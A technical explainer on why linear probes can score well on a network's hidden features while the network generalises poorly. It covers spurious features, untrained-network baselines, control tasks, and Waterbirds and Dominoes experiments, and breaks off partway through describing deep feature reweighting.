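# Why linear probes can score well on a network's hidden features when the network generalises poorly

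## What a probe score and a test score each measure

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and researchers call the lists between input and output the network's hidden features. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict a chosen label from those features, while keeping the network frozen. If the probe predicts well, the features evidently contain information about that label in a form that a linear model can use. Probes take little compute to train and work on almost any network, so they have become one of the most common tools for studying what goes on inside neural networks.

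A network can have a high probe score and still do badly on new data. For example, an image classifier may mistake most ducks photographed on dry land for land birds, even though a probe can pick out ducks from its hidden features nine times in ten. The probe score measures how well a linear function, fitted separately, can predict the label from those features. The test score measures how often the function the network learned gives the right answer. Several unrelated factors can make the two scores differ.

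### Encoder, readout and probe

Write the network as

f(x) = W φ(x),

as Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, do. Here φ is the encoder, which turns an input x into a vector of N hidden features, and W is the readout, a matrix with one row for each possible class. Multiplying the two gives one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. In a plain multilayer network, φ is everything up to the last hidden layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, φ(x) can be the final hidden state at the last position of the text, and W is the matrix that turns this state into a score for every item in the vocabulary.

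A probe on φ is a second matrix, V, which a researcher obtains as follows.

1. Freeze the encoder, run a set of labelled examples through it, and store the features φ(x) of each example next to its label.
2. Choose V to minimise the cross-entropy on these pairs, a loss that grows as the probability given to the correct label shrinks. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights.
3. Count how often Vφ(x) picks the right label on examples that played no part in step 2.

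Training the probe does not change the network's weights. The probe's labels can be those of the network's own task or something else, such as each word's part of speech.

Probing methods vary. Chou and colleagues fit V for 200 passes over the data with a strong weight penalty, so that a high score reflects structure in the features rather than memorisation, and they keep the network's split between training and test examples. In language models, probing every layer is common. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a typical recipe, in which researchers fit a logistic regression at each layer, score it by five-fold cross-validation (fitting on four fifths of the examples, scoring the remaining fifth, and rotating), and choose the layer with the highest AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The best of many noisy estimates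 is biased upwards, so the best layer's score should be treated as slightly high unless someone has checked it on fresh examples.

The method goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* placed probes at many points in a network to measure how suitable each layer's features were for classification. Probe accuracy rose with depth, even though no layer can contain more information about the label than the layer before it, a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probe's error on validation images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Some of that drop might come from later layers having more features, but the error still fell from 77% to 51% over six successive blocks with the same number of features. So the probe measures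 how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, which Alain and Bengio call linear separability, rather than the total amount of information there.

They also intended probes to help with debugging. They built a needlessly deep network with a connection that bypassed its first half, and the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers, even though the network trained. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem with no poor local minima, so the optimal probe depends on the features and labels, not on the starting weights. The method was meant to show where in a network the classes become easy to separate. Their experiments did not test whether the classes would remain easy to separate if the data changed.

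In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take high probe accuracy to mean that a property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden features of examples outside the probe's training set. They class this as a correlational finding. A low score is even weaker evidence, since the property may be absent or a linear function may be unable to recover it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of sentence structure, which nonlinear probes recovered more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

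### Four numbers

At least four different quantities go by the name of accuracy in this literature.

A probe's accuracy on its own training examples is nearly useless by itself. A linear classifier on N features can fit any labelling of N points unless the points are specially aligned. With 4,000 features and 2,000 labelled examples, a probe with no weight penalty will typically score 100% even if the labels are random. Alain and Bengio recognised this risk and reduced the number of features before fitting, in one network to a random 1,000 per layer.

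Papers usually report *probe accuracy on held-out in-distribution examples*, meaning examples from the same source as the training data, with the same statistical patterns. If a researcher fits the probe on half of the network's training set and scores it on the other half, however, the scored examples are new to V but not to φ, which may have arranged them unusually neatly.

*Probe accuracy under distribution shift* is the score of the same probe, without refitting, after a change in how inputs look or in which features go with which labels. Refitting the probe on the changed data would give an in-distribution score for the new distribution. Accuracy under shift can be much lower than in-distribution accuracy. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports linear probes that did well when fitted and tested on the same dataset but poorly when fitted on one dataset and tested on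 another.

*The network's own test accuracy* belongs to W rather than V. It too can be measured on in-distribution or shifted data, and "generalises poorly" can mean a low score on either.

A probe's held-out in-distribution score and the network's accuracy under shift differ in both the weights and the test data. Replacing W with V while keeping the test examples fixed isolates the effect of the weights.

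Even when both scores fall, the network's features may be intact, because the data may have become less informative. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to estimate an overall effect from several noisy studies, a task simple enough that the best achievable predictions can be computed. Garg then shifted the data so that sampling noise, instead of real differences between studies, dominated. Prediction error rose 12 to 15 times in all but the smallest model, and in the largest model the probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) for a key intermediate quantity dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best R² achievable from the full input also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47. Measured against the range between what simple inputs already predict and that ceiling, the probe recovered 78% before the shift and 82% after it, which indicates that the data had become less informative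 and the features had not degraded.

However, harder data explain only part of the network's extra error. Before the shift, the network's error was within 3% of an ideal estimator's, and afterwards it was more than twice the estimator's. The estimator has some advantage because it is given a quantity that the network has to infer, but the comparison still suggests that the network's output got worse in a way that the probe score did not reflect.

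### Same kind of function, different weights

When the probe sits on the last hidden layer and predicts the network's own task labels, the probe's matrix V and the readout's matrix W have the same shape and apply to the same features. Training could in principle have set W to any V that a researcher can find, so the probe has no extra expressive power. If it beats the readout on the same test examples, the cause must be a difference in the examples used to fit each matrix, the labels on those examples, or the fitting itself (how long it ran, with what penalty, and whether the encoder was still changing at the time).

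The argument does not hold at earlier layers, where the network applies further nonlinear steps between the features and the output and may lose or override information. It also needs care when the probe predicts something other than the network's task. For example, training fits a language model's readout to score the next word, not to classify sentences as true or false.

An experiment on federated averaging illustrates the last-layer case. In federated averaging, several clients train copies of a network on their own data, and a server repeatedly averages the copies into one. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) compares the averaged network with a last-layer probe on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When all ten clients had the same mix of classes, the network scored 68.3% and the probe 68.5%. As the mix became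 more uneven between clients, the network's score fell to 63.8%, 55.5% and finally 43.1%, while the probe's fell only to 67.5%, 66.9% and 64.7%. The probe was trained on the full training set each time, and the architecture stayed the same. The gap was 0.2 points when the clients' data matched, about what one would expect if the two are the same kind of function. It grew to over 21 points as the data and averaging that produced W differed more from the training that produced V.

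### An example with two features

The role of the data is easiest to see in a case small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a network sorts pictures into water birds (y = +1) and land birds (y = −1), which are equally common, and its encoder outputs two numbers, each +1 or −1. The first number, c, comes from the bird's shape and matches the label 90% of the time. The second, b, comes from the background, water or land, and matches the label 95% of the time in the training data. Given the label, c and b are independent.

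Shape is a core feature because it predicts the label in every setting of interest. Background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings. The 95% figure is realistic, since *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark of this kind.

Because the features are independent given the label, their evidence adds up on the scale of log-odds:

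log [P(y = +1) / P(y = −1)] = c · log(0.90/0.10) + b · log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.20 c + 2.94 b.

This is a linear function, so a readout trained by cross-entropy on plenty of data will converge to these weights. The background has the larger weight, so it determines the network's answer whenever the two features disagree, and the shape affects only the network's confidence. Following the background is the right policy on the training distribution, because the features disagree in 14% of pictures, with the background correct in 9.5% of all pictures and the shape in 4.5%.

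The readout's accuracy therefore equals the rate at which the background matches the label. This is 95% in-distribution, 50% with random backgrounds, and 0% when the background never matches the label. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) derives the same equality between accuracy and correlation strength for a small network that has learned almost nothing but the spurious feature. The readout in the bird example does equally badly, even though the encoder supplies the core feature well.

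A probe fitted to the same training data solves the same optimisation problem, so it learns the same weights and fails in the same places. If the probe is fitted instead to pictures with random backgrounds, the second term becomes b · log(0.50/0.50) = 0. This leaves 2.20 c, which is right 90% of the time regardless of the background.

| | In-distribution | Random backgrounds | Misleading backgrounds | Worst group |
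|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's readout | 95% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Probe fitted to the training data | 95% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Probe fitted to random backgrounds | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The final column gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of test examples where the model does worst. The groups are usually the combinations of label and spurious attribute, which here are bird type and background. The readout gets every picture right in the two groups with matching backgrounds and every picture wrong in the other two. Its average accuracy is still 95% because the mismatched groups make up only 5% of the data. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that making models larger improved average test error but worsened worst-group error.

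The table shows that with random backgrounds, a probe beats the readout by 40 points on identical features, and the whole difference comes from the data used to fit the probe. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes repairing the readout by fitting a new final layer in this way. On held-out in-distribution examples, the fragile probe scores 95% and the robust one 90%, so a researcher who picks probes by that score will choose the fragile one.

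Real networks behave similarly. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour matched a binary label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test. The digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time throughout. A network trained in the standard way scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% at test, while one trained on greyscale images scored about 73% on both. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced this task to two bits, much like the bird example. They found that the best predictor on the training data follows the colour and is wrong 90% of the time once the correlation flips.

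Unlike the encoder in the hand-worked case, a real encoder does not output the core feature as a separate number. If the background already predicts the label during training, the encoder may represent the shape poorly or mix it with the background. How much of the core feature remains in φ has to be measured.

### Where a gap can come from

The causes of divergence are distinct, and more than one can be at work in the same network.

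- The probe may do the learning itself, reaching a good score on features from an encoder that never learned the task.
- The readout may give the wrong weights to good features, as it does with the birds.
- A network trained on partly wrong labels may memorise them in its outputs while its features still separate the true classes.
- A language model's output may lean towards one answer by a roughly constant amount, so that it picks wrongly even though its hidden states distinguish the cases.
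- The network may simply not act on information that a probe can find, particularly at earlier layers or for labels outside its task.
- The probe may itself rely on a spurious feature, so that its in-distribution score says little about how it will do when the data change.

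## How a probe can score well on features that never learned the task

An untrained network performs at chance because its readout weights are random. Yet a probe on its hidden features can score well, sometimes almost as well as a probe on the same network after training. With many features, a probe can memorise its training examples, which raises its training score. Random layers also preserve much of the information in their input, often in a form that a linear function can use, which raises the held-out score too.

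### Memorising random labels

A linear probe for a yes-or-no label splits the feature space in two with a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a straight line on a page. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can reproduce, a result that *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) uses to explain how a linear unit becomes "a nearly universal classifier in high dimensions". A set of P points has 2^P possible labellings. If the points lie in N dimensions with no special alignment, the number that a hyperplane through the origin can separate without error is

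C(P, N) = 2 · [ (P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1) ].

For P points in general position in N dimensions, each of the 2^P possible two-class labellings can be separated by a hyperplane through the origin if P ≤ N. If P > N, the fraction of labellings that can be separated this way equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

Take 4,096 features, a common width for a language model of about eight billion parameters, and 5,000 examples with random labels. The probe can fit them perfectly unless 4,999 tosses produce more than 4,095 heads. The expected number is about 2,500 with a standard deviation of 35, so this would be a deviation of 45 standard deviations, with a probability below 10^−442. So a probe with no weight penalty can almost surely memorise random labels even when it has more examples than features. The odds are even at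 exactly twice as many examples as features, here 8,192, and then they collapse. At 9,000 examples, fewer than one random labelling in a quadrillion is separable. (Real features tend to bunch along fewer directions than they have dimensions, so the limit in practice may be lower.)

None of this helps on new examples, because a held-out example's random label is independent of everything the probe saw in training. The probe's expected accuracy on them is therefore 50%. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports this check on three models that process both images and text. With random labels on 1,000 hidden states per model, held-out accuracy averaged 48% to 49% and did not exceed 53% at any layer. Probes of the same design reached at least 99% accuracy in distinguishing inputs with the real image from inputs with no image or with noise.

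Training accuracy is also uninformative with real labels. In *RAPTOR* (2026), a linear classifier could separate the training set perfectly in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. Some of this separability must come from information in the features and some from the number of dimensions, but we can't tell from a score of 100% how much comes from each.

### Why an untrained network can pass a held-out test

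Real labels, unlike random ones, depend on the input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that this dependence lets a linear probe succeed on a random network if the network is wide and the labelled property varies smoothly with the input.

The argument works like an opinion poll. Suppose that each hidden feature is a random function of the input, ψ(x; ω), where ω stands for the randomly drawn weights. Suppose also that the property of interest, z(x), is a weighted average over all the functions that could have been drawn:

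z(x) = E_ω[ β(ω) ψ(x; ω) ].

A network with N features contains N random draws, ω₁ to ω_N. A probe that gives feature i a weight proportional to β(ω_i) computes the average over this sample instead of the average over the whole population. Its error shrinks as N grows, just as a poll gets more accurate with more respondents. For k properties, Kutluozen and colleagues prove that some linear probe has a total squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the network, once

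N ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ).

K is a bound on the size of any one feature. R measures how intricate the property is, and is large when small changes in the input change the property sharply. Doubling R quadruples the number of features needed. With k = K = R = 1, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 2,000 features, although tighter bounds exist.

The error is an average over the whole input distribution, so the probe also does well on held-out examples. But the theorem shows only that good weights exist, not how many labelled examples a researcher needs to find them.

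Kutluozen and colleagues then ran a simulation in which they knew the right answer. They drew pairs of numbers from a square, passed each pair through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to a two-layer network of adjustable width. They left some networks untrained and trained others to report the two numbers through a linear readout. They measured forward R², the share of variance in the two numbers that a linear probe on the features can explain. In untrained networks, forward R² rose with width and came close to 1 at about 100 features. At a width of 1,024, it was 1.000 for both trained and untrained networks.

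The untrained layers only had to preserve what the 256 cosines already provided, since the cosines were themselves random features of the two numbers. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) describes a similar result for small networks on synthetic data with two classes. Linear probes on the hidden layers scored 100% before training and after every pass through the data, so the score did not show whether the network was learning.

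### Three measurements beyond the probe score

Forward R² could not separate the trained network from the untrained one, so Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further measurements. They apply to data whose latents, the numbers that generated each input, are known. In a drawing, for example, a latent could be the position of an object. All three measure how prominent the latents are among the features, and are highest when the features are almost entirely a linear function of the latents.

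**Reverse predictivity** predicts the features from the latents instead of the other way round:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖φ(x) − A z(x) − μ‖² / E‖φ(x) − E φ(x)‖²,

with the matrix A and the vector μ fitted by least squares. It is the share of the features' total variance that is linear in the latents. To see how it can differ from forward R², imagine 768 uncorrelated features of equal variance, of which 12 are the latents themselves and 756 have nothing to do with them. A probe reads off the latents perfectly, so forward R² is 1, but reverse R² is 12/768, or 0.016.

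Reverse R² also has a ceiling. With r independent latents, it cannot exceed

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_N),

where the λs are the variances of the features along their principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which they vary, sorted from largest to smallest. The ratio R²_rev / C_r makes encoders with different spectra easier to compare. It can mislead by itself, since in the example with 768 features the ceiling is also 0.016 and the ratio is a perfect 1. Kutluozen and colleagues report it next to the raw figure.

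**Spectral concentration** measures whether the latents occupy the leading directions of the features:

SC = (1/r) · [ R²(p₁ | z) + … + R²(p_r | z) ],

where R²(p_i | z) is the share of variance in the i-th principal component that is linear in the latents.

**Transfer across conditions** is the correlation between a probe's predictions and the true latents when the researcher fits the probe in one condition, 1, and tests it in another, 2:

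ρ(1→2) = corr( V₁ φ(x), z(x) ), for inputs x from condition 2.

In the simulation at a width of 1,024, reverse R² was about 0.2 for untrained networks, 0.78 for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 0.99 for networks trained with it. Weight decay may raise the score because reading a latent from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights, so penalising those weights pushes the latents into high-variance directions. The untrained networks' score is close to that of their input, where a linear function of the two latents explained about 25% of the variance.

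The other two measurements distinguished trained from untrained networks less clearly at that width. Spectral concentration was 0.71 for untrained networks, up from 0.31 at a width of 64. When Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes to pairs near the centre of the square and tested them on pairs further out, the untrained networks reached an R² of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the trained ones.

### Six pretrained vision models on SVG-World

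To apply the measurements to real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. It has 10,000 images in each of two visual styles, underwater and Western, and the same latents control the layout in both. The probes predict 12 of these latents, two position coordinates for each figure. The table gives results for six vision transformers. Each cell lists the pretrained network's result first, then the result for an untrained copy of the same architecture.

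| Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
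| DeiT-B | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP-B | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

At these widths, between 384 and 1,024 features, random features do not match pretrained ones, so the limit that the theorem describes is still some way off. Even so, a linear probe on an untrained DINOv3-L explains 74% of the variance in the figures' positions. Pretraining raises reverse R² much more, by about eightfold in DINOv3-B, but no model in the table exceeds 38% of its ceiling. The positions are easy to decode but account for a modest part of the features' variance. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model decodes positions better than the smallest, although they account for a smaller share of its variance.

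Transfer across styles is weaker than the forward scores suggest. With DINOv3-B's features averaged over the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For the untrained copy, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. CLIP's correlation across styles is barely higher than its untrained copy's, so most of it may come from the architecture and the images rather than from anything CLIP learned.

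As a control, a linear probe on the raw pixels of the images, shrunk to 32 by 32, had a forward R² of 0.995 and a reverse R² at 42% of the ceiling, both better than every encoder in the table. High values on either measure can therefore come from the way the images were drawn. On dSprites, a benchmark of simple shapes on a plain background, an untrained DINOv3-B had a reverse R² of 0.61, while the pretrained one had only 0.09. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that features are mostly linear in the chosen latents.

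### Comparing against an untrained network

The obvious remedy is to report the probe's score on an untrained copy of the network next to its score on the trained one. The difference is then an estimate of what training added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The recipe is to re-initialise the network at random B times, run the same probe on each copy, and compute

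p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

The paper applies the test with 100 random copies to BERT, a language model from 2018, and to the small language model Pythia-160m. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, it found a difference only in the middle layers. For the latitude and longitude of places named in the text, probes on the word vectors at Pythia's input already reached an R² of about 0.45. Passing the vectors through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so training helped here, but by less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

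*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares pretrained models of brain recordings with untrained copies. The untrained copy did as well or better in 9 of 23 pairings of model and task type. Probes on untrained networks can also outperform probes on trained ones when most of the training labels are wrong, as in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026).

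An untrained network's score depends on its random initialisation and on the probe's weight penalty. In the EEG comparison, two random initialisations of the same network differed by 0.03 on average and by as much as 0.115, so a single untrained copy is an unreliable baseline. In Kutluozen and colleagues' study, the untrained DINOv3-B had a forward R² of 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. Its features vary much less than the pretrained model's, so the same penalty constrained its probe more tightly. Using the fixed penalty would have more than doubled the apparent gain from pretraining.

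According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe can score well on an untrained network because much of the part-of-speech information is already present in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. This explanation fits better than that of Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), who in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* call the result nonsensical and a sign of overfitting, arguing that random features encode no linguistic property. Their view seems too strong, because a probe that merely overfitted would do badly on held-out examples, and these probes do well on them. They are more convincing when they argue that accuracy alone is a poor way to compare features, because it leaves out how complex a probe has to be to reach it.

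### Control tasks and selectivity

An untrained baseline changes the features and keeps the labels. A control task does the reverse. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for part-of-speech tagging, where the probe has to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. In the control version, every word in the vocabulary gets one random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always be a preposition. These tags follow no rule of language, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

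selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Unlike the random labels discussed earlier, the control lets a probe do well on held-out text by memorising. A new sentence consists mostly of words from the probe's training data, so a probe that can identify each of these words from its features and has memorised its tag will get it right. The same shortcut is available in real part-of-speech tagging, because most words usually have the same tag each time they appear.

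Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe on its first layer scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on real tags, but the second could have reached most of its score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its score on real tags by a tenth of a point and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

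Selectivity also alters the comparison with an untrained network. A linear probe scored 96.3% on the output of an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's layer, although accuracy alone would suggest that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Word identity was harder to recover from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied more on information the layer had computed from context.

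Recent studies adapt the control to the shortcuts in their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) puts the control in the inputs to a model trained on computer code. To find neurons that respond to a "for" loop, Wilam subtracts their response to the word "for" where it does not start a loop, such as in comments and strings.

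Control tasks rest on the doubtful assumption that only the probe can learn them. ELMo's features contain the identity of each word, so they help with any task that depends on word identity, even a random one. This can make selectivity misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method that steers the language model with a learned prompt scored 74.5% on a random-tag control. That score would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

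### When a restricted probe misses what is there

Selectivity favours weak probes, and a weak probe can miss information. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the language model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its hidden states while it was still reasoning. A linear probe got 31.9% right. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position in the text, got 88.0%. The same attention probe trained on random labels got only 28.2%, roughly chance for four options, so the extra flexibility had not simply let it memorise. The linear probe alone would have suggested that the hidden states contained little information about the answer.

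Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make the general argument. They take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information I(T; R) between a label T and the features R, that is, how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe q provides a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy loss. The better the probe, the tighter the bound, so one should always use the best probe available, however complex. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the features encode the property or the probe has learned the task, because learning the task from the features is how one shows that the information is there. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a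 language consists in part of having memorised its words.

The argument holds for the quantity Pimentel and colleagues define, but they also show that this quantity reveals little about a network. If an encoder never gives two different inputs the same features, the input can in principle be reconstructed from the features, so they contain exactly as much information about any label as the input did. This applies to BERT and would apply equally to an untrained network that kept its inputs distinct, so with perfect probes, training would make no difference to the result. Training can, however, change how easily the information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues end by recommending that researchers measure this, but they don't propose a way to do so. Others have. For example, Immer and colleagues propose a Bayesian score for pairs of features and probes, and *Information-Theoretic Probing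 with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels.

The right probe therefore depends on what one wants to know. A good held-out score from a flexible probe shows that the information is present in some form, which is relevant at an early layer because the rest of the network could still transform it. A good score from a linear probe shows that a linear function can extract the information, which is more useful to know at the last hidden layer because the readout is also linear. Neither result shows that the network learned to represent the property. Showing that requires a higher score than the same probe achieves on untrained copies of the network, and a control task can indicate how much of the excess might be memorisation.

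## Good features that the final layer weights wrongly

A network can learn a core feature and represent it linearly in its last hidden layer, yet still answer wrongly because its final layer gives too much weight to something else. This is the clearest case of a high probe score alongside poor test accuracy. The two-feature bird example assumed that the encoder supplies the core feature. Most evidence that real encoders often do this comes from two artificial kinds of dataset, Waterbirds and Dominoes.

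### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by pasting birds from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another. The network has to tell water birds from land birds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, 50% do, according to the construction notes on Hugging Face. The 4,795 training images divide as follows.

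| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, describe the smallest group as 56 water birds on land, but some papers swap the two kinds of bird. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2021), for example, lists 3,498 water birds on water and 56 land birds on water. The 95% rule holds for both versions, so it can't be used to tell which is correct.

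Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on these images in the standard way. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, and its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set. Its accuracy in the worst test group was only 60.0%, so it had evidently memorised the rare training images without learning a rule that covered new ones. A much stronger weight penalty prevented the memorisation, but accuracy in the worst group fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% at test, because fitting the common groups lowered the average loss more than fitting the rare ones.

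Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that the network had learned more than the background, even though these results are what one would expect if it had not. They trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

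| Training images | Ordinary test images | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

In the third row, where training included no minority groups, the network did worse than a coin toss on its worst group, yet it classified 94% of the birds correctly once the background was removed. This test used the network's own final layer rather than a probe, so that layer must already have given the bird features sensible weights, which the background features outweighed in the full images. Consistent with this, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

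The same thing happened when the task was reversed, so that the network had to name the background and the bird became the spurious feature. A network trained without minority groups scored 36.1% in its worst group and 92.7% once the birds were removed.

One reason for caution is that all these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that includes dozens of bird species. The networks may have learned the bird features during that pretraining, before they were exposed to any spurious correlation.

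### Dominoes

Kirichenko and colleagues' Dominoes experiments avoid this problem because their networks started from random weights. Each image is one small picture above another. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the spurious feature. The bottom picture determines the label and is harder to classify. It shows a handwritten 7 or 9 in MNIST-MNIST (MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits), a coat or a dress in MNIST-Fashion, and a car or a truck from CIFAR-10 in MNIST-CIFAR. The top picture agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. In the test images, all four combinations of top and bottom were equally common.

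With 100% agreement, the networks followed the top digit and scored 0% in the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the features from the last convolutional layer, using validation images with balanced groups. In MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion, this probe classified the bottom half with high accuracy even in its worst group. With 95% or 99% agreement, probes on all three datasets nearly matched networks trained on the bottom half alone.

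A probe can score well on features from a network that never learned the task, so the 0% networks need a baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues measured one by training an encoder on only the top digits and then fitting the probe to complete images. This gave just over 92% on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion but only 61.4% on MNIST-CIFAR. At 100% agreement, probes on the original encoders clearly beat this baseline only on MNIST-MNIST, by 99% to 92%. On the other two datasets, they did about as well as probes on encoders trained without any coats or trucks. So a network can learn a core feature it doesn't need for predicting its training labels, but it doesn't always do so. At 95% and 99% agreement, the probes beat the baseline on every dataset, which suggests that a few exceptions in the training data are enough to make an encoder learn the core feature.

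A further experiment used coloured digits in five classes, each with its own colour. When colour matched class in 99.5% of training images, a small network scored 0% on the worst group, while a refitted readout scored 80.4%. When colour matched class in every training image, the scores were 0% and 77.3%. A network trained without the colour correlation scored 94.5%.

### Deep feature reweighting

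If the features are good and only the final layer is wrong, replacing that layer should repair the network. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, is one version of this approach.

1. Train the whole network on the full, unbalanced training set in the usual way. This step needs no group labels.
2. Freeze the encoder, discard the readout, and compute the features of a held-out set whose groups are known. Rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance one.
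3. Balance the held-out set by keeping every example from the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each of the others.
4. Fit a new readout to the balanced set by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Choose the strength of the penalty beforehand by fitting on one half of the held-out data and scoring the worst group on the other.
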